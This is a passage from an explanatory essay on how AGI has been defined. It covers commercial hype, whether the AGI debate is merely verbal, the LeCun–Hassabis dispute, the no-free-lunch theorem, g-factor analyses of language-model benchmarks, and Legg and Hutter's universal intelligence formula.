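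The move away from learning is probably more important. In 2007 Wang and Goertzel asked what a system could learn to do from experience, whereas most of the later company definitions are based on what it can already do and how well. McKinsey's guide is an exception, since it describes AGI as matching humans' ability to learn intellectual tasks.

### Whether commerce changed the meaning

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the fullest case that commerce drove the term's success. He argues that AGI became mainstream only in 2018, when OpenAI made it respectable among companies, investors and journalists. He uses "deep hype" to mean promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now. He says this vagueness helps a company raise money, because different investors can imagine different products and there is no date by which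 the company can be proved wrong. He quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, which called AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere".

AI Now's description does not fit the term's history. AGI researchers had been holding conferences for a decade before OpenAI published its charter. They left the definition open when they had very little to sell and the field had hardly any money. Companies therefore did not create the vagueness, though they may well have benefited from it.

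Fletcher and Khan make the more limited claim that the companies' definitions are "political instruments" that direct attention to certain abilities and help to justify a company's existing business. For instance, a company that sells software to employers has an obvious reason to measure AGI by work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds that choosing economic value as the measure is a value judgement, and that this judgement is unusually explicit in OpenAI's definition.

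But a work-based definition can also appeal for other reasons. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% of economically valuable work. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, was forecasting when AGI would arrive, and chose this definition because it tracks how much AI would change society, however it was built. Gubrud's reason in 1997 was similar. He wanted to know how the balance of power would change once armies and factories no longer needed people, and how the machines had learned to do the work hardly mattered for that question.

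Commerce explains the spread of the term better than it explains the change in its meaning. Without DeepMind, OpenAI and their investors, AGI might have remained the name of a small conference. But Simon had already used human work as a standard in 1965, and writers on risk had their own reasons to be interested in machines that surpass people. Showing that a company changed the definition for profit would require evidence of how it chose the wording, but Belsunces Gonçalves relies mainly on public statements and on who stood to gain.

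## The view that the dispute is about a word

Because the meaning of AGI has changed so often, some people suspect that the dispute is only about the word. On this view, once people know what GPT-6 Astra can do, where it fails and what it costs to run, there is no further fact about whether it is AGI, and they can only decide whether to call it that. The view is older than the term, and its holders usually trace it to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory behind computers.

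### Turing and the submarines

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with another. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people commonly use "machine" and "think", finding it would take something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He asked instead whether a digital computer could do well in a game where an interrogator reads typed answers and tries to tell it from a human being. Later in the paper he called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he expected that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport (2025), a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, argues that Turing was right even though today's language models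 may not be intelligent.

Turing was less dismissive of the original question than his famous phrase suggests. He said that he could not altogether abandon it, because people would disagree about whether the new question was a fair substitute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* calls the new question more precise and "somehow related" to the old one, and most of the later disagreement is about how the two are related. Turing also answered a long list of claims about what no machine would ever do, such as learn from experience or do something really new. Most of these claims are about machines, and people can argue about them without using the word "think".

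One objection on the list comes close to denying that machines can be general: a machine cannot have as much diversity of behaviour as a man. Turing replied that this was just a way of saying that a machine cannot have much storage capacity. He put the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester at about 165,000 binary digits. His reply makes a vague complaint measurable, but storage only limits how varied a machine's behaviour can be and doesn't determine how varied it is. A memory card holds far more than the Manchester computer did, yet it has almost no behaviour.

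The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave this view its best-known image in a talk in Austin, Texas. In *The threats to computing science*, Dijkstra (1984) said the question of whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He aimed the remark at Turing, whom he accused of looking for criteria to settle the question, apparently overlooking that Turing had dismissed it too. Dijkstra thought such speculation had left computing scientists confused about their subject, when their real challenge was to write programs without getting lost in the complexity.

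The linguist Noam Chomsky made the stronger claim, in his 1992 essay *Explaining Language Use*, that whether computers think is a decision about how broadly to use the word "think". He compared it to whether submarines swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineering did not require either usage. Fooling people into taking a submarine for a whale would not show that submarines swim, or that they don't, because there is no fact to discover.

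Another argument in the same essay applies even more directly to AGI. According to Kobele's course notes *Chomsky 1992 (Part 4)*, Chomsky held that people have no intuitions about invented technical terms, which mean whatever a theory specifies. A poll would at least find a common usage for everyday words like "think" and "swim", but researchers invented the term AGI and defined it in many ways. If Chomsky is right, a strong feeling that Astra "just isn't AGI" is not evidence of anything until the person says which definition they mean.

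### Taking the word away

Turing, Dijkstra and Chomsky each declared a question empty, but none gave a general way to tell whether a dispute is verbal. David Chalmers gave one in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence, in the words they have left, that they still disagree about. That disagreement must have been part of the original dispute. Two people arguing about AGI may also disagree about OpenAI's share price, but that does not make their argument about AGI substantive. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise, it was probably verbal.

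Chalmers allows for one exception. Some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express them, in which case the parties may be unable to restate a real disagreement. This might happen with consciousness, but it is unlikely with AGI, since nearly everyone who uses the term can say in other words what they mean by it. The parties should also ban close relatives of "AGI", because a person who gives up the term and then insists that Astra lacks "true intelligence" is having the same argument with a different word.

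An argument from 2023 mostly disappears under this test. Researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They said it could solve hard problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law without special prompting. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Without the phrase, both sides say that the model did many different things well and some badly. A critic who suspected that GPT-4 had already seen the test questions would still have something to argue about, because that dispute is about its training data.

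Suppose a company wants an AI agent to order stock for a warehouse, using in-house software that nobody outside the company has seen. One manager says the agent is AGI and will manage, and another disagrees on both points. If they avoid the term, the first predicts that the agent will learn the software in about a week, as a capable new employee would, and will notice when a supplier's figures look wrong. The second predicts that it will do well while the orders resemble ones it knows, then make the same mistakes repeatedly. They still disagree, and the company can find out who is right by trying the agent under supervision.

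*The Relativity of AGI* offers a formal way to make such claims precise. It writes "agent *A* is AGI" as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), where *T* is a family of tasks, *μ* is how often each task comes up, *Π* is a way of scoring the agent's performance, and *B* is a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The paper argues that sweeping claims about AGI are "not false but undefined" until someone specifies all four. This works much like Chalmers's test, because two people who specify them differently can see that they were making different claims.

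The paper also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make an agent stop being AGI. How much this matters depends on how the change is measured, and the paper allows more than one measure. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the warehouse agent averages 0.9. If one task in every hundred is replaced by a task that the agent fails completely, its average falls by at most 0.01, so it would stop being AGI only if it had barely qualified. But if every task changes slightly, because the order form has a new layout or the suppliers start to abbreviate product names, the agent might fail all of them, even though each is still close to the old one. The two managers disagree about whether it would, and no definition of AGI would settle their disagreement.

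The test can also isolate the part of a claim that doesn't depend on the word. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, according to Fletcher and Khan. She said Claude's coding was comparable to that of the company's top software engineers. People can check that comparison without defining AGI, by giving Claude and the engineers the same work.

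### Vague, harmful or contested

People who agree that much of the argument is about a word draw different conclusions about the term, and often fail to separate them. Some say the term is vague, some say it does harm and researchers should drop it, and some say people will always fight over it because of what it is worth to them. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, "bald" is vague but does little harm, while an exact formula for ranking schools can do a lot of harm if teachers begin to teach for the ranking.

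AGI is a vague term, because it has borderline cases. Some critics go further and call it meaningless, as the AI ethicist Shannon Vallor did at a meeting, according to Ball's *Was the Turing test always meaningless*. That seems too strong, because if the term had no meaning, the claim that AGI is impossible would be as meaningless as the claim that it is here. Fletcher and Khan point out that people who deny that AGI is possible also assume that someone could define it.

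To remedy the vagueness, Aguilera Briones recommends what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which means replacing a defective everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a purpose. Researchers would then ask what they need the concept of AGI for and which definition would serve that purpose, instead of asking what AGI really means. Their answers may differ, since an economist who wants to forecast wages has no reason to use the same definition as an engineer who wants to know whether a robot can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

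In a 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors argue that the term AGI does harm and that AI research should not treat AGI as its north-star goal. They describe six traps. Talk of AGI makes researchers seem to share a goal when they don't. It encourages bad science, because nobody can test a claim about something so loosely defined. It makes choices about values look purely technical. It lets researchers put off deciding what their systems should be general enough to do. Commercial incentives and luck can determine which goals the field pursues. People outside a small group get little say. They ask researchers to name more specific goals, pursue a greater variety of them, and include more people in choosing them.

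Some of these harms clearly come from the term. Two laboratories that say they are building AGI can easily believe they are working on the same problem when they are not. Other harms might well outlast the term. A company that gave it up could pursue "superintelligence" with the same money and the same small group of decision-makers. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, already prefers "transformative AI". He would measure it with an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Transformative AI would have arrived once agents could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This test is clearer than most definitions of AGI, but it would not widen the choice of goals or the group of people who choose them.

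Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to a different use of the term in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. The first atomic explosion was a milestone because everyone could see that it had happened and it changed the balance of military power almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no AI capability will be a milestone in this sense, because businesses and institutions take years or decades to adapt to a new technology. Defining AGI by what a system can do therefore reveals little about when its effects will come, and if AGI is defined by its effects, people can recognise it only long after it is built. Either way, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives governments and businesses nothing to act on.

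Most of the essay's argument does not depend on the word "AGI", although its title sounds like a remark about the word. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who expect AI systems to take over AI research soon and to improve themselves faster and faster. The two sides would disagree about how quickly the world will change even if nobody used the term.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a milder complaint in August 2025, when he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because different companies and people defined it differently. He mentioned one definition, AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, and objected that the nature of work keeps changing. He was objecting to the term's unclear meaning and did not suggest that OpenAI should pursue a different goal. Aguilera Briones noted in June 2026 that Altman had questioned the term's usefulness while his company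 was still raising money on the promise of building AGI. Three months later OpenAI launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

That commercial value is one reason to think a better definition would not end the argument. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an "essentially contested concept", with art and democracy among his examples. Calling a country a democracy both describes it and credits it with an achievement. The achievement has several parts, and people weigh them differently. One person may care most about fair elections and another about equality between citizens. Each can give good reasons, and facts about the country will not settle which part matters more. A committee could publish an official definition, but the people it left out would see this as taking a side in the dispute.

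Aguilera Briones finds that the concept of intelligence, including general intelligence, has several of the features on Gallie's list. The concept is complex, it expresses a value judgement, new cases can change how people apply it, and rival groups use it while knowing that others dispute it. He therefore predicts that evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the disagreement. Fletcher and Khan similarly treat AGI as a contested area of research, and deny that it is a milestone a winning company could declare.

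AGI only partly fits Gallie's account. Gallie also required the rival groups to recognise a common exemplar, an original achievement that each claims to carry on, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, but some AGI researchers never took people as their model. The term also does not always express approval. Gubrud used it in 1997 to warn about automated war, and some people who use it now want AGI banned. But the label always confers importance, which companies seeking investors and campaigners seeking a ban both have reason to want.

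Ordinary ambiguity would also explain why the disagreement has lasted so long. Giving each definition its own name is one way to tell the two explanations apart. ARC Prize could call its property "human-like learning efficiency", and OpenAI could call its own "economic outperformance". If the term is merely ambiguous, both should accept the new names, because each could still say everything it wanted to say. If they kept arguing about which property deserved the name AGI, that would support Gallie's explanation.

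### Real differences and blurred edges

Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* rejects the submarine comparison, which people use to argue that only a machine's behaviour matters, not what goes on inside it. Swimming usually means moving through water by moving parts of the body, so whether submarines swim depends partly on how they move. This is a fair reply to Dijkstra, because how a thing works can be highly relevant. A submarine and a seal may cross a harbour equally fast, but only the submarine has a propeller that a stray rope can jam. Similarly, knowing how a model reaches its answers may help people predict where it will fail. Chomsky, however, could accept all of this and still say that whether to call both kinds of movement "swimming" is up to the speakers of the language.

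Defenders of the term can also say that a vague word may mark a real difference. Nobody can name the second when day becomes night, but people still plan their lives around the difference. The General Problem Solver was not AGI by any definition in serious use, and a machine that could learn and do everything that any human can would satisfy nearly all of them. These clear cases are enough to show that the term isn't meaningless, but they don't help classify Astra if it falls between them.

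In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with the destination of a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Whether the driver has arrived becomes more ambiguous only as she gets close. A driver leaving Chicago knows she is outside the Bay Area and which way to go. A day or two later she may be passing through towns that only some people count as part of it. She could then reasonably say that the question has become silly, even though the name was useful to her for two thousand miles.

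Irving's comparison explains why a term that was good enough for setting a research goal in 2007 could cause so much confusion in 2026. It also weakens the argument, which Altman's remark might seem to support, that a term that is useless now must always have been useless. And it suggests that the confusion may be a sign of progress, since there were no borderline cases to argue about when every machine fell far short.

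Irving's comparison works only if everyone is driving to the same place, as the Bay Area is a single region despite its blurred edges. ARC Prize's criterion, the ability to learn, and OpenAI's, the ability to outperform people at work, may be more like San Francisco and Los Angeles. Both cities lie roughly west of Chicago, so two drivers could share the road for a long way before finding out that they wanted different ones. Blurred city limits would not explain their disagreement. The comparison also does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, because they doubt that much will change on the day AGI is reached, wherever people draw the boundary.

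## The view that there is no general intelligence to define

Some people would object to AGI even if everyone agreed on a definition. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American. She also called AGI a good marketing slogan, but her main argument is that different problems call for different abilities, some of which interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing so quickly, which also makes them poor long-term planners. Gopnik expects machines to face similar limits.

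Gopnik can make this claim without using the disputed term, so by Chalmers's test it is a claim about the world. She can predict that a system built to learn very quickly will plan badly, and a machine that did both very well would be evidence against her claim. But such a trade-off does not rule out broad competence. Adults learn more slowly than small children, yet they still learn, and they plan far better.

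Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts that IQ tests measure general intelligence, and thinks they reflect the values and conditions of a particular time. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which he says was out of the question a few hundred years ago, but that does not make them more intelligent than the adults of the past. People have accumulated knowledge and now teach children to compute instead of to grow food. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a fixed amount of intelligence, but a weaker reason to deny that people have any general ability, since people with much the same brains have learned both farming and calculus.

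Melanie Mitchell criticizes AI researchers for leaving the physical world out of AGI. She told the magazine that common definitions dropped it once it was obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. On her account, the "general" in AGI now covers much less than what people can do, though she is not denying that general intelligence exists.

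### LeCun and Hassabis

The best-known denial comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. In late 2025, when he was about to leave Meta, he said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense". He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His favourite example is chess, because playing it well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people don't have the memory for that. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length.

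Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argued that a general system has an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains and large AI models to be approximate versions of the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He also drew a different lesson from chess, pointing out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

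In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), denying that human intelligence is universal or general in Hassabis's sense. They argue that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, which they doubt, people have so little memory, time and attention that they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but they say he is good only by human standards, because a program that beats him is not especially hard to write.

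Neither argument gives a useful test of generality. Being an approximate Turing machine is a low bar, since any laptop is one. A person differs from a new laptop in how much they can learn in a limited time from limited data. LeCun's bar is too high, because every finite system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A person and a pocket calculator both fail it, even though the person can handle a far wider range of problems. Neither man disputes that Carlsen loses to computers or that people invented chess, so this part of their disagreement is about what "general" means.

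Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues prefer a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills, and they leave "useful" undefined. This goal is broader than the one in OpenAI's charter, which is limited to most economically valuable work, but they refuse to call such breadth general. They anticipate the objection that this is semantics, and argue that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal. They think the belief that humans are general has led researchers to aim at imitating humans, which is too narrow.

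LeCun also disagrees with much of the industry on questions that a change of vocabulary would not settle. On the podcast he called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional, and he does not expect language models to reach it. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports a later post in which LeCun, by then at AMI Labs, suggested that these models aren't intelligent. His reason was that real intelligence shows when someone solves new problems without prior training, an ability that researchers can test for in models.

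### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Hassabis and LeCun's group both refer to the no-free-lunch theorem, which people often cite as proof that general intelligence is impossible. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimisation in 1997.

For example, someone picks three mushrooms, learns that the first is safe, and has to predict whether each of the other two is safe or poisonous. There are four possibilities. One forager assumes that the others are like the first, another assumes the opposite, and a third guesses "safe, then poisonous".

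| The two unseen mushrooms | "Both safe" | "Both poisonous" | "Safe, then poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 2 right | 0 right | 1 right |
| Safe, poisonous | 1 right | 1 right | 2 right |
| Poisonous, safe | 1 right | 1 right | 0 right |
| Poisonous, poisonous | 0 right | 2 right | 1 right |
| Average | 1 right | 1 right | 1 right |

The remaining guess, "poisonous, then safe", also averages one right answer. The theorem generalises this result. If every possible labelling of the unseen cases counts equally, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on those cases. In the version for search, all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, provided they never try the same candidate twice.

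The result depends on treating every possibility as equally likely, but in real woods, mushrooms that grow together are often of the same species. Suppose that, once the first has proved safe, there is an 85% chance that both of the others are safe and a 5% chance of each of the other three possibilities. The first forager now averages 1.8 right answers out of two, the second 0.2 and the third 1.0.

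The theorem therefore allows a learner to do well across all the problems that share some structure. The first forager's assumption, that similar things behave alike, is useful for medicines and building materials as well as mushrooms. A hundred unseen cases have more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible labellings, but almost all of them follow no pattern that anyone could learn, and nobody needs a machine that handles those. Some formal definitions of intelligence favour structured problems. Legg and Hutter's, for example, gives simpler environments more weight.

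The theorem does rule out a learner that beats the others without assuming anything about the world. This supports Hassabis's concession that finite systems have to specialise to some degree. *The Relativity of AGI* separately argues that no machine could solve every problem, because some problems have no general solution. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. So universal intelligence is impossible if it means solving everything, but none of this counts against a system that can learn to do most of what people need done.

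Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument about resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. That would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but a person who has learned to read does not have to learn again for every book. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can hurt when they compete. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry not to match a specialist at proteins, unless it specialises internally. That exception is large, because some big models already send each input to a specialised part of the network, and a single system built that way could be both broad and expert without contradicting their argument.

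### The g factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are very different. He proposed that a single quantity, *g*, accounts for this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reviews this research and reports that the single number that best summarizes a person's scores typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation between people. Independently designed test batteries give values of *g* that correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts school results, job performance and health.

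Some psychologists think *g* reflects a single cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think many processes produce the correlations between tests, without any one of them being general. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on a sample of many small processes, so any two tests overlap. Suppose there are a hundred independent processes of equal weight, and each of ten tests uses fifty of them at random. Two tests will share about twenty-five, which gives a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. A single score for each person will then capture about 55% of the variation across the ten tests, which is well within the range found in real test results, even though probably none of the hundred processes is used in all ten. According to another theory, mutualism, abilities help each other develop, as when reading builds the vocabulary that makes further reading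 easier.

Even finding a single cause of *g* would not settle LeCun's question, because *g* describes differences between people and is weak evidence of how much people can do. If twenty pocket calculators had batteries of varying strength, those with weak batteries would make mistakes in addition, division and square roots alike. The twenty sets of scores would yield a strong general factor, even though every calculator could do only arithmetic.

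### Common factors in language models

Researchers have recently applied the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) as a test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, has the largest sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) use scores from a public leaderboard. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the group's own collection of scores.

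| Study | Models | Tests | Variation that the main factor captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks from one benchmark | 72% of the variation the factors explain |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of a model separately | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Epoch AI | All with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |

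Most of these figures are higher than the human ones, partly because the samples mix old and new models. As Epoch AI warns, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so such a sample will show strong correlations whatever the tests measure. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. Once he adjusted for it, the factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell by about 15 percentage points, from 74.5%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removing the trend over time cut the main factor from 90% to 77%. A common factor remains, though the sample of nineteen models is very small.

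Kearns suspects that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. Size accounts for 47% of the variation in it, but after he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. When he included size in the statistical model and also rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, three factors replaced the single dominant one. He takes this to show that the general factor was an illusion. But rescaling alone gave almost the same three factors, so the change seems to come from the rescaling. And if larger models are more capable across tasks, a factor that tracks size could still reflect a general capacity.

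The number of factors also depends on the method. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60. By the usual criteria, his own data support only one factor, but three factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark better than one did, at least with the simple linear methods that worked best. Haznitrama and colleagues, who found a single factor, caution that many popular benchmarks may be measuring the same thing, so adding more of them reveals little about breadth.

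*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports evidence for trade-offs of the kind Gopnik describes. With the main factor removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. The paper interprets this as gains in one skill at the expense of another, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same figure. The main factor is almost a plain average of the five scores, so the remainders after subtracting it sum to about zero. Five such remainders with similar spreads have an average correlation of about −1/4 whether or not the skills compete.

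A common factor lets someone who knows a model's scores on several benchmarks make a good guess at its score on another of the same sort. It does not show why the scores are correlated, and Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a weak second factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 scored highest. Those models were unusually good at acting as agents and less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

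People could have this disagreement about machines without using the words "general intelligence". In the deep world, a company that improves its model's coding should also get better bookkeeping at no extra cost. In the contingent world, it has to pay separately to improve the model's bookkeeping, and tasks that nobody pays to improve may hardly get better.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close when they gave ten models from 2025 three tasks adapted from clinical psychology. The models' combined scores correlated strongly with their average on standard benchmarks (0.86), as the deep view would predict. But scores on one task, completing a grid of abstract pictures,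 had almost no correlation with that average (0.09).

In another of the tasks, the test-taker must search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any already known to be empty. Eleven people did almost perfectly once they could see a record of their past moves, so their difficulty had been remembering them. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version even when given the full record. A factor that ranks models against one another does not show this difference between models and people.

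## The view that general intelligence is a capacity to learn and adapt

LeCun and his co-authors reject the phrase "general intelligence", but they would still judge a system by how quickly it learns new skills. Other researchers think general intelligence is the ability to learn new skills, so they want to know how a machine handles a task that neither it nor its makers prepared for.

Three definitions are attempts to make this idea precise. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a formula for an agent's success across a vast range of environments. Pei Wang describes the conditions under which an intelligent system has to work. François Chollet compares the skill a system reaches with the knowledge and practice it needed to get there. These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. A gigantic table that listed a good response to every possible situation would be extremely intelligent by Legg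 and Hutter's definition, but it would have no intelligence by Wang's and almost none by Chollet's.

### Legg and Hutter: success across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many earlier definitions into one, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

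One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Guessing one head is then right in 18% of rounds, and guessing two is right in 81%. An agent that learns will notice the bias and switch to guessing two.

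Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by adding up its expected rewards in all environments, after giving each environment a weight:

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| *μ* | One environment, such as the coin game |
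| *E* | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| Σ | The sum over every environment in *E* |
| *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup> | The total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ* |
| *K*(*μ*) | The complexity of *μ*: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> | The weight of *μ*, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
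| *Υ*(*π*) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The formula doesn't mention learning, but it gives higher scores to agents that learn fast. No agent knows at the start which environment it is in, and rewards count from the first round, so an agent that works out the rules early collects more than one that reaches the same level later.

The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, and infinitely many equal weights would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence should be preferred. IQ tests rely on it too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to continue with 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers and then gives 58.

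To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets 0.6 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.6 |
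| Weighted total | | | 0.250 | 0.169 |

The specialist scores highest even though it fails in two of the three environments, which is odd for a measure of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low, below a crude learning program that only keeps statistics on which actions have led to rewards. But Deep Blue's low score depends partly on chess being complex. The specialist in environment A scores 0.250, while an equally narrow one in environment C would score only 0.001.

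In the measure's defence, the generalist in this example is strange, because an agent that can earn 0.6 in a complex environment should earn more in a very simple one. A more natural learner might earn 0.95 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.3 in C, for a total of 0.257, which narrowly beats the specialist. But 93% of that total comes from A. The measure mostly reflects how well an agent handles very simple environments, so it is little help in judging whether a machine could learn to run a warehouse.

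*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the choice of weights. It welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A preference for simple explanations works when simple explanations are often true, just as the first forager's assumption about mushrooms worked in woods where similar things grow together. Legg and Hutter built the assumption that simple explanations are often true into their weights. That may be sensible, but it is still a choice, which fits the argument in *The Relativity of AGI* that nobody can define generality without saying how much each task counts.

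The complexities also depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the shortest program runs. A pattern that takes two bits to describe in one programming language may take ten in another. If a program of *c* bits lets a new machine imitate the old one, switching to the new machine raises no complexity by more than *c* bits. But a difference of only eight bits changes a weight by a factor of 256. Suppose that on another machine environment A takes ten bits and environment C takes two. The specialist's score falls from 0.250 to 0.001 and the generalist's stays at 0.169, so their ranking reverses although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution to the problem.

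Finally, nobody can compute the score. Confirming that a program is the shortest description of an environment means ruling out every shorter one, which the halting problem makes impossible in general. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity of any kind, although no one can check for them all. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed every one. This is a good reply, and it also applies to other capacity definitions.

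The definition still has to be turned into a test. Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environments at random and replacing *K* with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already done something similar with letter puzzles such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called it "not straightforward". Nobody knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is devoted to processing information from the senses.

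### Wang: adaptation when knowledge and time run short

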